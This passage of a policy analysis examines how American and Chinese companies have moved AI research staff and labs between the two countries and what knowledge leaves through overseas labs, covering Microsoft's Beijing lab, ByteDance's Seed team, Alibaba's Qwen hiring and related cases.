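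The real figure could be higher or lower. Microsoft's engineers could refuse and keep a job, at least on paper. An order would remove that option, which should persuade more people to go, and researchers with international reputations may find it easier to settle abroad. But people with the most valuable skills have the best offers at home, and the Reuters sources singled out senior engineers among those who left. Older staff are also more likely to have children in school and parents to look after. A relocation could therefore lose the most experienced people at a higher rate than the average suggests.

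A supporter of relocation could reply that keeping these people was never essential, because an engineer who leaves for a Chinese company takes only what they already know and loses access to Microsoft's later advances. That is a fair reply if the aim is to stop new American knowledge from reaching China. It is much weaker if a government wants the work itself to stop, because the engineers can continue it for another employer.

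### New labs in Tokyo and Singapore

Microsoft has also shifted its Asian research away from China by hiring elsewhere. On 9 April 2024, a month before the transfer offers, it announced a lab in Tokyo as part of a two-year, $2.9 billion investment in Japan (Microsoft, 2024). The lab opened on 18 November.

When it announced the opening, Microsoft (2024) said the lab would study four subjects: embodied AI (systems that perceive and act in physical or virtual surroundings), the effects of AI on society, well-being and neuroscience, and AI for industry. It presented these as Japanese priorities and promised internships, joint projects and visiting posts for young researchers. The lab's head, Yasuyuki Matsushita, said it would draw on Japan's "rich talent pool". He had previously worked at Microsoft Research Asia, according to Microsoft Research's *Introducing Yasuyuki Matsushita*.

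The Singapore lab opened on 24 July 2025, according to Chambers in *New Microsoft Research Asia lab in Singapore to drive AI research*. It is Microsoft Research Asia's first in Southeast Asia and has support from the Singapore government's Economic Development Board. Microsoft plans to use the lab to develop specialised foundation models and agentic AI for healthcare, finance and logistics, and to work with the hospital group SingHealth on more precise diagnosis. Microsoft also signed a five-year research agreement with the National University of Singapore and will help train its doctoral students. The Singapore lab seems closer to frontier AI than the Tokyo one. Its stated goals include breakthroughs in the foundations of AI, and Microsoft was advertising for foundation model researchers there a few months after it opened.

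Microsoft did not mention transfers from Beijing when it announced its Tokyo and Singapore labs. It mostly described local recruitment and local partners. Some Beijing researchers may have moved to these labs anyway, and Reuters groups both with Vancouver as labs that Microsoft opened after Washington began tightening its AI export rules.

For a company that wants to reduce its sensitive work in China, opening labs elsewhere is easier than relocating researchers, because nobody has to uproot a family and nobody resigns in protest at being asked to move. But it is slow. Tokyo took seven months from announcement to opening, and a new lab needs years to build a research group of any depth. The Beijing lab also won't shrink unless Microsoft stops replacing people who leave. The May 2024 report of a hiring stop suggested that it might, but in September 2026 Microsoft still described Beijing and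 Shanghai as the lab's major sites.

### The Azure job cuts

The later rounds at Azure were harsher. In October 2025 Microsoft cut Azure jobs in China and offered relocation to Australia, according to The Next Web. In early June 2026 some Azure staff in Beijing and Shanghai received an email saying their roles would end. Two people estimated that this round would affect 200 to 400 workers, according to *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026), which gave their leaving date as 6 July. Severance was based on length of service, plus up to seven months' pay, and some workers could move to Canada.

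Feng counts this as at least the third round of downsizing in two years. Employees linked it to tightening data rules in both countries, and Microsoft again described an optional transfer for eligible staff. Engineers who turned down Seattle in 2024 could stay with Microsoft in Beijing, but those who turned down Canada in 2026 lost their jobs, and colleagues who were not offered a transfer did not have that option.

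The Next Web interprets the Canadian option as a way to keep expertise while taking it out of Chinese jurisdiction. That is plausible for the engineers who were offered it, but Microsoft let the others go in a city full of Chinese technology companies, which would be odd if its main fear was that their knowledge would reach Chinese employers. It seems to have wanted to keep certain engineers and save the cost of employing the rest. Neither Feng nor The Next Web reports how many accepted the offer, a figure that would show how engineers respond when they can't keep their old jobs.

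The cuts also spared much of Microsoft's Chinese workforce, including its developer division, the Software Technology Center Asia and the Microsoft AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou. Feng does not mention the research lab. Azure is a special case because a local partner, 21Vianet, runs its mainland service separately from Microsoft's global cloud. The October and June rounds therefore reflect changes in cloud engineering and provide almost no evidence about whether Microsoft is moving AI research.

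Reuters reported in April 2025 that Wicresoft, Microsoft's first joint venture in China, would halt operations there, with layoffs mainly in a 2,000-person team that did outsourced work for Microsoft (carried by Fidelity as *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*). These were contract staff, not Azure engineers or researchers. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026) reports that, according to corporate filings, at least 15 Microsoft branch offices and joint ventures in China have closed in the past five years, and that five company sources called this a strategy of retreat.

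Most explanations for the retreat would give Microsoft reason to shrink in China even if it had no worries about what its researchers knew. Since 2017 the Chinese government has encouraged its agencies to buy domestic software, which hurts sales of Windows and Office. Trivium China's *Is Microsoft quiet-quitting China?* (2025) suggests that Microsoft was quietly reducing its risk of breaching US sanctions. Trivium calls this a guess, based on the closure of the Shanghai IoT lab and Microsoft's decision to cut off some services to Sun Yat-sen University and the genomics company BGI Group. Microsoft cites competition, regulation and technological change.

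### Other American companies

IBM's withdrawal was larger than any single round of Microsoft's, and IBM made less effort to keep its staff. In August 2024 it announced that it would shut its China Development Lab and China Systems Lab, which employed nearly 1,700 people, according to Caixin's *IBM Pulls R&D Units Out of China* (2024). ITIF dates the closure of IBM's Chinese research operation to 2025, perhaps because the work took time to wind down. The Development Lab, at least, was mainly an engineering centre, since it worked on application software.

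Jack Hergenrother, the IBM executive who announced the closure to staff in an online meeting, blamed a declining infrastructure business and did not mention geopolitics, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM shutters China R&D facilities, blaming declining infrastructure business*. IBM planned to move the research and testing work to its sites in other countries. It told Qian (2024), in *IBM to Shut China R&D Division, Impacting 1,000 Jobs*, that it would compensate everyone who lost a job. Unlike Microsoft, whose offers moved engineers and let some of their work follow them, IBM moved the work and left most of the people in China, where any local firm could hire them.

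Amazon usually puts its AI researchers in product teams, but its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, announced an AI lab in Shanghai in 2018. Caixin's *Amazon to Shut Down Shanghai AI Lab Amid Strategic Shift* (2025) reports that Wang Minjie, a scientist at the lab, wrote on the messaging app WeChat in July 2025 that it would close because of "strategic adjustments between China and the United States". Caixin describes it as the cloud business's last overseas AI lab. Wang was not a spokesperson, and Amazon was also cutting jobs in its American cloud teams that month, so cost may have been a factor too. The consultancy McKinsey was similarly cautious and told its China unit, which has more than 1,000 workers, to avoid generative AI projects, according to Financial Times sources cited by SiliconANGLE (2025).

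Google had pulled out of China in 2010 over censorship and cyberattacks. Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that it was overreacting. Google still did some work in China in 2019, when the American general complained about it.

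## Research offices of ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese firms in the United States

While American companies were closing research sites in China, Chinese companies were hiring AI researchers in California. Because the companies are Chinese, these labs might weaken Beijing's promise of restraint. The companies publish little about the labs, and most of what outsiders know comes from job advertisements and anonymous sources. These are enough to establish that some of ByteDance's American staff have worked on its main language model, but not how many do so now.

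### The first wave

Chinese internet companies had offices in Silicon Valley long before ChatGPT. In late 2018, CNN's *Why China still needs Silicon Valley* gave the number of staff that four of them had there, which add up to about 700 people.

| Company | Silicon Valley staff, late 2018 | Main work there | Latest sign of AI research in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 350 | Sales, cloud computing, payments, and a new lab for chips and AI | Recruiting for its Qwen models in November 2026 |
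| Baidu | About 200 | Translation, robotics and self-driving cars | Much reduced by November 2024 |
| Didi (ride-hailing) | More than 100 | Product development and safety technology | Unclear |
| ByteDance | More than 50 | New features for its apps | Recruiting for its Seed team in October 2026 |
| Tencent | Not given | Games, cloud services and AI | Parent AI Lab disbanded in March 2026 |

Most employees in Chinese technology firms' US offices were not researchers. Alibaba opened its first US office in 2000 to persuade American businesses to sell on its shopping sites, and Didi's US team built products for markets such as Brazil and Mexico. The clearest examples of research labs were Baidu's AI lab and the one Alibaba opened in Sunnyvale in 2018, under a $15 billion plan for research sites in several cities around the world.

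Baidu's US research centre was the best known. At its peak in 2017, it employed several hundred people, according to the Financial Times, with prominent scientists such as Andrew Ng and Adam Coates in leading positions. Ng announced his departure in March 2017, the same week that Baidu presented a second Silicon Valley site, Business Standard reported. Baidu put both sites under Ya-Qin Zhang, who had once run Microsoft's research and development in Asia. Other senior people also left, and the Financial Times's sources blamed conflict inside the company and worsening US-China relations. CNN's figure of 200 for 2018 is consistent with a shrinking lab, although CNN and the Financial Times may have counted different groups. It is unclear whether Baidu still does any AI research in the United States.

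In May 2017, Tencent announced an AI lab in Seattle under Yu Dong, a former Microsoft scientist who also became deputy head of the company's whole AI Lab (Reuters, *Chinese Social Media Giant Tencent Steps Up Its A.I. Push*, 2017). The office was in the suburb of Bellevue, and Built In Seattle lists it at the same street address as an office that Baidu opened after buying a local chatbot company. Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs* (2025) reported that Yu left Tencent at the end of 2025. Three months later, Tencent disbanded the AI Lab, kept only its centre for working with universities, and moved some of the staff to the team behind its Hunyuan models (Caixin, *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul*, 2026). Some of the Seattle lab's researchers may still work in Bellevue for the Hunyuan team, but Tencent has not confirmed this.

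These labs depended on a few well-known leaders and on their companies' strategies, both of which changed quickly, and they shrank without an order from either government. A list of such labs in a 2018 treaty between the two governments would have been badly out of date by 2026. It might well have left out ByteDance, which in 2018 had about 50 people in Silicon Valley working mainly on app features.

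### ByteDance's Seed team

ByteDance set up Seed in 2023 to build its large AI models, including the one behind Doubao, its popular Chinese chatbot. 雷峰网 (Leiphone)'s *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* put the team at about 1,000 people in December 2026. They work on language, images, video, speech, robotics, science and AI agents. Seed has labs in China, Singapore and the United States, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), but ByteDance does not publish how many people work in each country.

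By November 2024 ByteDance had the most established AI operation of any Chinese company in California, according to the Financial Times. One research team there was adding AI features to TikTok. Another worked on the Doubao language model with colleagues in China and Singapore, according to multiple people familiar with the matter. Their account is the best public evidence that a Chinese company's US staff have worked on one of its leading models. The California staff reported to Zhu Wenjia, who ran model development mainly from Beijing.

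In early 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind, to lead Seed's basic research, and several technical leaders who had reported to Zhu began reporting to Wu (TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025)). In October 2025 Zhu began reporting to Wu as well. According to 雷峰网, Wu talked to more than 100 core researchers, found that their groups cooperated poorly, and pressed them to share data and code and to meet more often.

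This reorganisation makes it harder to say in which country ByteDance builds a model. Different groups supply the data, algorithms and computing systems needed to train a large model, and a fault in any of these can delay the others. In the second half of 2025, training of the next Doubao model became unstable, and several teams spent about three months adjusting its design and data. If California staff belong to such teams, they can help build a model without access to the chips that train it, and an inspection of the data centre would not reveal their contribution.

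In February 2026 ByteDance was advertising nearly 100 US jobs at Seed, in San Jose, Los Angeles and Seattle, according to a Bloomberg report that The Star printed as *ByteDance building out artificial intelligence team in US*. ByteDance had just sold parts of TikTok's US business to non-Chinese owners to calm fears about national security, but it kept its own presence in the country.

The jobs varied widely in how much they would matter to a promise of restraint. Some involved producing "international data" for ByteDance's language models, which learn from text that staff collect, write or check. Data work needs few chips, so a limit on compute would not affect it, although better data can make a model of the same size more capable. Other jobs involved improving ByteDance's tools for generating text, images and video. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video model, that month, and Hollywood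 studios soon accused it of copying their work.

The most ambitious jobs were in the Seed Edge initiative, where researchers would develop "general intelligence models" with "human-like learning abilities, interaction capabilities, and tool-use proficiency". 雷峰网 reports that Seed sorts its research into three tiers: Base trains and delivers the current model, Focus works on the next generation, and Edge does long-term exploration. The American recruits for Edge would do work far removed from ByteDance's current products, but similar to the research that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict.

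ByteDance also wanted biologists, physicists and chemists in the United States to build models for drug discovery. Seed's published work in this field includes research on predicting and designing protein structures. A promise about frontier models might well not cover such specialised models, although a tool for designing proteins may raise its own safety concerns.

Another advertisement, on ByteDance Seed's website, was for a research scientist in machine learning systems in Seattle or San Jose. Researchers in this field design software that divides a training run among thousands of chips and keeps them busy. Like the infrastructure research at Microsoft's Vancouver lab, their work gets more out of the same hardware, so the draft treaty would probably restrict it too.

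These advertisements do not prove that ByteDance hired anyone. The company did not answer Bloomberg's questions about them and has not said how many of the jobs it filled. One advertisement can bring in several people, and an employer may leave one online without planning to hire soon. Some new staff replace people who leave. Jiang Lu, who had worked on video generation at Google, joined ByteDance in 2024 and moved to Apple the next year, according to 雷峰网. If ByteDance had filled 100 jobs with newcomers and lost nobody, its US staff would have grown by about half the size of Microsoft's Beijing lab. The total is probably well into the dozens, since ByteDance already had several teams in California in 2024, but a more precise estimate would be guesswork.

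### Safety researchers in San Jose

In October 2026 ByteDance's AI lab, Seed, announced a new department called Alignment & Preparedness. Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend, and preparedness means getting ready for dangerous abilities before a model has them. Yan Lin heads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, according to an internal email described in TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Seed moved its Responsible AI team and some of its chat model staff into the department, then advertised for ten more researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose.

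The Shanghai newspaper The Paper called this the first standalone safety department at a Chinese frontier lab. Some of its staff were already at Seed, so the ten new posts are a better measure of what ByteDance has added.

The planned work covers most of what Western developers mean by AI safety. The staff will write rules for how models should behave and build tests of whether models follow them, according to 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026). They will look for better safety training methods at each stage, from initial training on huge amounts of text to later training that rewards good answers. They also plan to have models attack one another automatically, which exposes weaknesses faster than human testers can. For risks that nobody has identified yet, they want systems that monitor a model, block harmful behaviour and trace its cause.

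According to TechNode, the department will also try to keep AI agents within the limits their users have authorised, and will address the risk that advanced models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A duty to test models before release would mainly address the weapons risk.

Seed also promised the department computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, but did not specify a number of chips, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). A small safety group could hardly use as much computing capacity as a team training a full-size model, so the promise probably means access on similar terms. Seed made the promise in a recruitment notice, which is meant to attract applicants, and outsiders cannot check whether Seed keeps it. Seed says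 it will seek independent testing but has not named a tester.

Anyone ByteDance hires for San Jose will work under American law. If China promised to have every frontier model tested before release, and ByteDance did some of its testing in California, Chinese officials could not enter the San Jose office, just as American officials cannot enter Microsoft's Beijing lab. The US government could also stop the San Jose staff from working on a Chinese model. But ByteDance could move the tests to Beijing or Shanghai, where it is hiring for the same department. There are only ten new posts across the three cities, so China's promise would not depend on the American site.

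ByteDance's San Jose staff might even make a Chinese promise easier to believe. American officials have few ways to learn how Chinese developers test their models, and some of ByteDance's testers would live in California. They could explain their methods to American experts if ByteDance allowed it, and a court might order them to give evidence in an investigation. But this would also give ByteDance a reason to keep its most sensitive results in China, much as Microsoft kept its researchers in China out of the teams with early access to GPT-4. ByteDance's American safety staff could then vouch for the testing methods but not for the most important results.

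Permitting the safety work while banning the rest would also be hard, because ByteDance Seed wants its ten recruits to do both. A better way to train a model to follow its rules may also be a better way to train it to write software. A treaty that restricted research on training methods would either need an exception for safety, which developers could abuse, or stop useful safety research too.

### Alibaba, Meituan and Moonshot

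The Financial Times reported in November 2024 that ByteDance was one of several Chinese companies expanding in California. Three people familiar with the matter said Alibaba was recruiting an AI team in Sunnyvale and had approached people who had worked at OpenAI and the largest American technology companies. A former OpenAI researcher described being bombarded with messages from Chinese firms, which offered jobs and tried to learn about the researcher's experience at OpenAI.

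The Sunnyvale team was to work on Accio, a search engine that helps merchants find suppliers. Alibaba advertised for an applied scientist, a machine learning engineer and a product marketing manager, so the site looked at least as much like a product team as a lab. An Alibaba recruiter told candidates that the company planned to turn the team into a separate start-up. If that start-up had its headquarters in California, its home state would be the United States, even if Alibaba still owned most of it. It isn't clear whether Alibaba went ahead.

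The Financial Times wrote that no rule stopped the American arms of Chinese companies from using advanced chips in US data centres, but it did not report that any of them had done so to get round the US chip ban. TrendForce's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up Silicon Valley AI Talent Hunt* (2024), which relied on another outlet's retelling of the newspaper's story, said that Chinese firms were getting round the ban by acquiring such chips through data centres in America.

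By late 2026 Alibaba's American recruiting had moved much closer to frontier research. In *独家丨阿里加码北美招聘，Qwen团队今年已吸纳数百名AI人才*, a Leiphone article, 胡 (2026) cites several headhunters who said that Alibaba was stepping up its search for top researchers in North America. Headhunters earn money when companies compete for staff, so they have some reason to exaggerate. The North American branch of Qwen, the team that builds Alibaba's main AI models, had openings in model research, training, multimodal systems, agents and data. One source said that several hundred people had joined Qwen worldwide during the year, but the article does not say how many were in North America. Alibaba had also abolished the traditional ranks for these jobs, partly to attract outsiders.

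Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, resigned in March 2026, and Zhou Hao, whom Alibaba had recruited from Google DeepMind, was expected to take over the later stages of training, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. In November an online publisher claimed that Zhou had left too. Alibaba denied it and said it would sue (TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026)). Recruits from Google like Zhou and ByteDance's Wu Yonghui don't necessarily enlarge a Chinese company's American lab, since they may move to China. Closing the American labs would not stop this kind of hiring.

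Meituan, best known for food delivery, began building a team in California in 2024 after its executives worried that they were falling behind in AI. The chief executive brought back a co-founder, Wang Huiwen, to run a new unit called GN06, which explored ideas such as menu translation and AI companions. Some of its members divided their time between the Bay Area and Beijing. This complicates any rule based on where people work, because the same person would move between American and Chinese law. Meituan has since trained a language model with 560 billion parameters, but it is not publicly known whether anyone in California worked on it.

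Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the chatbot Kimi, had an even smaller American presence, which did not amount to a lab. One of its founders, Wu Yuxin, lived in San Francisco, where Wu would be harder for Chinese officials to reach than in Beijing. Wu worked on large models that handle images as well as text, and had previously been at Meta, the self-driving car company Cruise and Google.

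### What the job postings can show

Almost all AI hiring by Chinese firms is in China. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), from the institute Epoch AI, covers postings from six companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba) as they stood in June 2026. Of the postings with a stated location, 93 percent listed at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, and 63 percent listed Beijing.

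The 93 percent figure includes jobs offered in a choice of Chinese and American cities, for example either Beijing or San Jose, so more than 7 percent of the jobs may have been open to people in America. Seed offered its ten safety posts this way, listing two Chinese cities and one American city.

The remaining 7 percent, at most about 112 postings, covers every job outside the three hubs, including those in other Chinese cities, Singapore and Europe. But ByteDance alone had nearly 100 openings in the United States four months earlier, and MiniMax, which makes companion and video apps, had 16 in San Francisco in June. Together those exceed 112. ByteDance may have closed many of its American postings by June or listed some of them with a Chinese city as well, or the sample may have missed some of them. The study is a good guide to how heavily these companies concentrate their hiring in China,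 but it doesn't reliably show how many people they want to hire in America.

Even a complete count of American postings would include jobs that have nothing to do with research. Wu and colleagues mention MiniMax's 16 San Francisco openings in a discussion of the company's sales abroad, which brought in 73 percent of its revenue in 2025. They don't break the jobs down by type, so some or all of them may be in marketing. Z.ai was also looking for someone to win American corporate customers.

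The postings are better evidence of the kind of people a company wants. Chinese companies asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, against 5.5 at leading American labs. Part of that gap comes from counting campus recruitment as zero years, but among postings that gave a figure, the Chinese average was still only 3.4. This may help explain why Chinese firms have offices in California. At home they hire many recent graduates, while the people they approached in Silicon Valley had already worked at OpenAI or Google. About 85 percent of openings at the leading American labs are in San Francisco, which makes it an obvious place to recruit such people.

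Recruiters write directly to the most sought-after researchers, as Alibaba's did in 2024, so these researchers may never answer an advertisement. A count of job postings therefore probably understates the hiring of senior people, who matter most to a lab's research, and gives more weight to openly advertised routine engineering jobs.

Job postings also contain technical details. One ByteDance advertisement required experience with CUDA, the software that programmers use to run Nvidia's chips, so the company still relied on them. Another favoured people who knew Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon, which suggests that ByteDance was looking for alternatives. Neither advertisement shows how many chips the company has or where they are. Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and found none. That is weak evidence that they don't, because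 a company has no need to mention such rentals in a job advertisement.

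## What knowledge leaves through an overseas lab

Governments worry about who works in overseas labs mainly because of what those people learn there and take elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, accuses Microsoft of having "trained a generation of Chinese AI experts" and of passing on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance state.

That accusation combines four things that leave a lab by different routes. Researchers publish results that anyone can read. They develop skills and take them along when they change jobs. They know unpublished methods, such as which data to throw away or which settings kept a training run from failing. Some can also copy model weights or code. Restricting access to files doesn't stop former employees from using what they know about training models, so a remedy for one kind of loss may do nothing about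 another.

### Published results

A published result is available in every country at once. A firm can prevent this only by delaying or withholding the paper, which makes hiring harder because many researchers want to publish. In Microsoft's account of the Beijing lab's first 20 years, Eric Chang, a senior director there, credited its recruiting success to generous funding and open academic work.

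The best-documented case is MS Celeb, the face database that senators later asked Smith about. Microsoft released it in 2016 with 10 million pictures of about 100,000 people. *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016) describes a facial recognition competition that Microsoft also ran. Fourteen teams finished, and most of the entrants that gave an affiliation came from China. According to Fortune (2019), companies that used the pictures included IBM, Panasonic, Nvidia and Hitachi, as well as the Chinese firms Alibaba, SenseTime and Megvii.

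Megvii matters most here because it supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021), which traces the pictures through more than 100 research papers, cites a 2018 paper by three Megvii researchers that used them. This doesn't prove that the software Megvii sold was trained on Microsoft's pictures, a claim repeated in The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

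The case also has little to do with the Beijing lab. Guo and Zhang, two of the five people who created the collection, gave Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond as their address in *One-shot Face Recognition by Promoting Underrepresented Classes* (2017). Megvii could have downloaded the same pictures even if Microsoft had never opened a lab in China.

The lab's influence was indirect. Guo and Zhang built their own face recogniser on a 34-layer residual network, a design that Kaiming He and colleagues had published from Beijing. Zhang is almost certainly the Zhang Lei whom 雷峰网 profiled in October 2026 and who spent 12 years at the Beijing lab before moving to the United States in 2013.

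Microsoft deleted the collection in 2019 "because the research challenge is over", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, but this did little to stop it from spreading. Harvey found that the files had reappeared by June on a file-sharing network, where a Chinese AI company was the main distributor. A competition that autumn offered cropped versions of the faces as a 25-gigabyte download.

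### The papers with a military university

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. In April 2019, AFP reported that researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab had written at least three papers with NUDT scholars in the previous year (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). Three papers from 2018 fit that description.

Two of the papers are about software that reads a passage and answers questions on it. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) deals with questions that the passage doesn't answer. Its system first picks the most plausible answer, then a second model checks whether the sentence containing that answer supports it. If the two models' combined results indicate that the passage probably doesn't contain an answer, the system doesn't give one. It scored 74.2 on a standard test, where people scored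 89.5.

The other reading comprehension paper is closer to the research that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict, because its method got more out of each chip. Combining several separately trained networks usually gives better results than using one, but running them all takes much more computation. In *Attention-Guided Answer Distillation for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2018) trained one small "student" model to imitate the combined output of 12 "teachers". The student scored 88.1, compared with 88.5 for the teachers and 86.6 for the same network trained in the ordinary way, and it ran 12 times faster than the teachers.

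The third paper, *Faces as Lighting Probes via Unsupervised Deep Highlight Extraction* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), drew the most criticism because it concerns faces. It works out the lighting in a scene from the shiny spots on a person's face, so that a phone app could add a virtual hat with realistic shading. Two of its four authors listed both NUDT and a Canadian university, Simon Fraser, and only one worked for Microsoft in Beijing. The method estimates lighting and does not track people, although The Dispatch describes it as a way of tracking through analysis of faces. Harvey's suggestion that it could be used in three-dimensional face recognition is more plausible.

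Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told AFP that methods like these "could very well be contributing" to the crackdown in Xinjiang. Neither she nor AFP cited a case of police or soldiers using the methods. Microsoft replied that the research complied with US and local law and was published so that everyone could benefit. Andy Chun, a computer scientist at City University of Hong Kong, similarly argued that publishing the work showed the whole world how to reproduce the results.

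### Skills

Chun is right about the results, since NUDT got nothing from the papers that other readers didn't, but a student can also learn skills by working at the lab. Minghao Hu, the NUDT student who was first author of both reading papers, did the work for *Read + Verify* as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, according to a footnote. The other reading paper has a similar note. Ming Zhou of Microsoft was a co-author of that paper, and he headed the language group behind a 2018 system that Microsoft said could answer questions about a document roughly as well as a person.

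A student from a military university trained with one of the strongest groups in the field. An intern there would learn which ideas had failed and how to find the fault in a bad training run, things that papers rarely explain. The footnote is good evidence that this training took place, but it doesn't show what Hu did with it later or whether the Chinese military benefited.

A firm has the most control over who learns its skills when it decides whom to hire. Microsoft has since closed its internships to students of military institutes and, according to ChinAI's *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities*, to students of several other universities with defence ties. A firm can pay trained staff to stay or use contracts to delay their move to a competitor, but some will leave anyway.

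According to a Chinese magazine feature (Wang 2016), more than 500 former members of Microsoft's lab were at large Chinese technology companies, including a president of Baidu and the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. The lab, with a staff of about 200, would need high turnover to produce that many, so the figure probably includes former interns. The lab's alumni association includes interns and visiting scholars as well as employees, according to Microsoft Research. It has branches in Seattle and Silicon Valley as well as in Chinese cities, so some former members took their skills to the United States.

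The careers of one small group show how the skills spread. In 2002 Microsoft wanted Windows to find faces in photographs and had two teams at its Beijing lab compete to write the software. Zhang Lei, who had finished a doctorate less than two years earlier, led a few colleagues and interns against an established expert. According to 雷峰网, existing programs made about one false detection for every correct one. Zhang's team cut false detections to 1 percent in three months and won.

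Zhu Long, a member of Zhang's team, later founded Yitu, which sells facial recognition for security cameras. Another former colleague, Wang Changhu, became a director of ByteDance's AI Lab and then started an AI video company now worth more than $2 billion. Colin Huang, who interned under Zhang, working on image search, founded the online retailer Pinduoduo.

Some of these careers are better evidence than others. Zhu worked on face detection at Microsoft and then built a business on recognising faces, so the link to the lab is close. Huang's success at selling cheap goods online probably owes little to sorting pictures as an undergraduate. The profile also celebrates Zhang, so the writer had reason to make the connections sound strong.

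A larger difficulty is that the lab chose from China's best graduates, many of whom would have done well anywhere. Measuring what it added would require comparing its interns with applicants it narrowly rejected, and neither Wang nor 雷峰网 does anything like this. Insiders still think the effect was large. Chang called the network of former staff "one of our greatest contributions to Chinese R&D". An industry expert quoted by Heston and Zwetsloot argued that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later without the lab. Both statements are opinions, but Microsoft claimed credit for the same effect that its critics complain about.

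### Unpublished methods

People also take unpublished methods with them when they leave, but those methods go out of date. Someone who knows how a company trained its latest model has information that competitors want now and may not want in two years. A firm can protect that information by telling fewer people, as Microsoft did when it kept its researchers in China out of the early GPT-4 teams. This works best for secrets from elsewhere in the company, because the lab's own researchers will always know how their own experiments went.

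Such a transfer is hard to document because the person who passes on a secret and the company that receives it both have reason to keep quiet. In the closest case on public record, Chinese recruiters in California tried to question a former OpenAI researcher, who did not say that anyone had given them what they wanted.

Economists can look for the effects instead. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track how AI staff moved among 16,000 US firms, then estimates whether firms become more productive after hiring from one another. Recruits from firms with few layers of management and lean teams made their new employers more productive, while recruits from other firms brought smaller gains or none.

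This suggests that what a recruit brings depends on how the previous employer organised the work as well as on its technology. The way the Beijing lab was organised may make its former staff valuable. Chang said that it kept bureaucracy "very light" and got its money from Microsoft's central budget, so researchers didn't have to spend time looking for funding.

But the study covers moves within the United States, and it can't distinguish a secret method from general skill, since both raise productivity. A firm that attracts staff from well-run competitors may also have been improving already. The best economic evidence on foreign labs is still the consensus in Dachs's review that host countries gain from them, though that consensus concerns research in general rather than AI.

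### Weights and code

Model weights and code leave a lab as files, so they are easier to guard than anything else in it. A firm can keep them in a few data centres, let staff in other countries use the model only over a network, and require approval for every copy.

Critics of Microsoft's lab do not point to any theft of model weights or code. The Dispatch's account of the company's record in China covers papers, former staff and the face pictures. Roger Cressey, a former US National Security Council official, told The Dispatch that Microsoft had given source code to China. He did not connect this with the lab, and code that a company hands over under an agreement has not leaked. But firms often keep thefts quiet, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nothing has been taken.

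### How much research happens abroad

Counting labs overstates the overseas share of American AI research. Heston and Zwetsloot counted 62 AI labs run by four American companies in October 2019, of which 42 were outside the United States and about six were in China. They also counted AI staff at those four companies plus Amazon and Apple, using LinkedIn profiles that listed at least one of 46 AI skills. In May 2020, 68 percent of these staff worked in the United States, and nearly half of the worldwide total worked in the San Francisco and Seattle areas.

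The staff count is the better guide to where the knowledge is, but it probably misses some staff in China, where LinkedIn is much less popular than in America. It also includes people who merely list a skill such as building chatbots. The counts are more than six years old and predate IBM's withdrawal from China. About 85 percent of the labs in North America and Europe did some basic research, while most of those elsewhere concentrated on applications and products. Microsoft's Beijing lab, known worldwide for its papers, is therefore a poor guide to the typical American lab in China.

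Far more knowledge crosses the border with students and job changers than with the staff of these labs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that AI breakthroughs rarely stay in one country, cites MacroPolo's finding that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. Many of them went to America for graduate school and stayed to work. Any who later return to China take American experience with them without having worked in an overseas lab. The figure doesn't measure how many return, and it predates the recruiting drives of 2024 to 2026.

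### What the owners get back

Microsoft gets a lot from its lab. Harry Shum, then the company's head of AI and research, wrote that the China team had contributed to nearly every Microsoft product. That was a public relations claim, but the face detection software from the 2002 contest did go into Windows.

The company also gets people from the lab. In 2013 Shum asked Zhang Lei to move to the United States and help improve Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Within about a year and a half, Zhang had built a system that could recognise 200,000 well-known people with 99 percent accuracy, according to 雷峰网. When Microsoft trains a researcher in Beijing and moves them to Redmond, the United States gains a specialist educated at a Chinese university.

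Former staff can also remain useful to Microsoft. Chang said that many keep close ties with it when they start companies or become professors, and that Microsoft relies on such partnerships. Microsoft invested more than $1 billion in research and development in China in the decade to 2018. It presumably expected a return, and part of the money paid for the training that its critics now object to.

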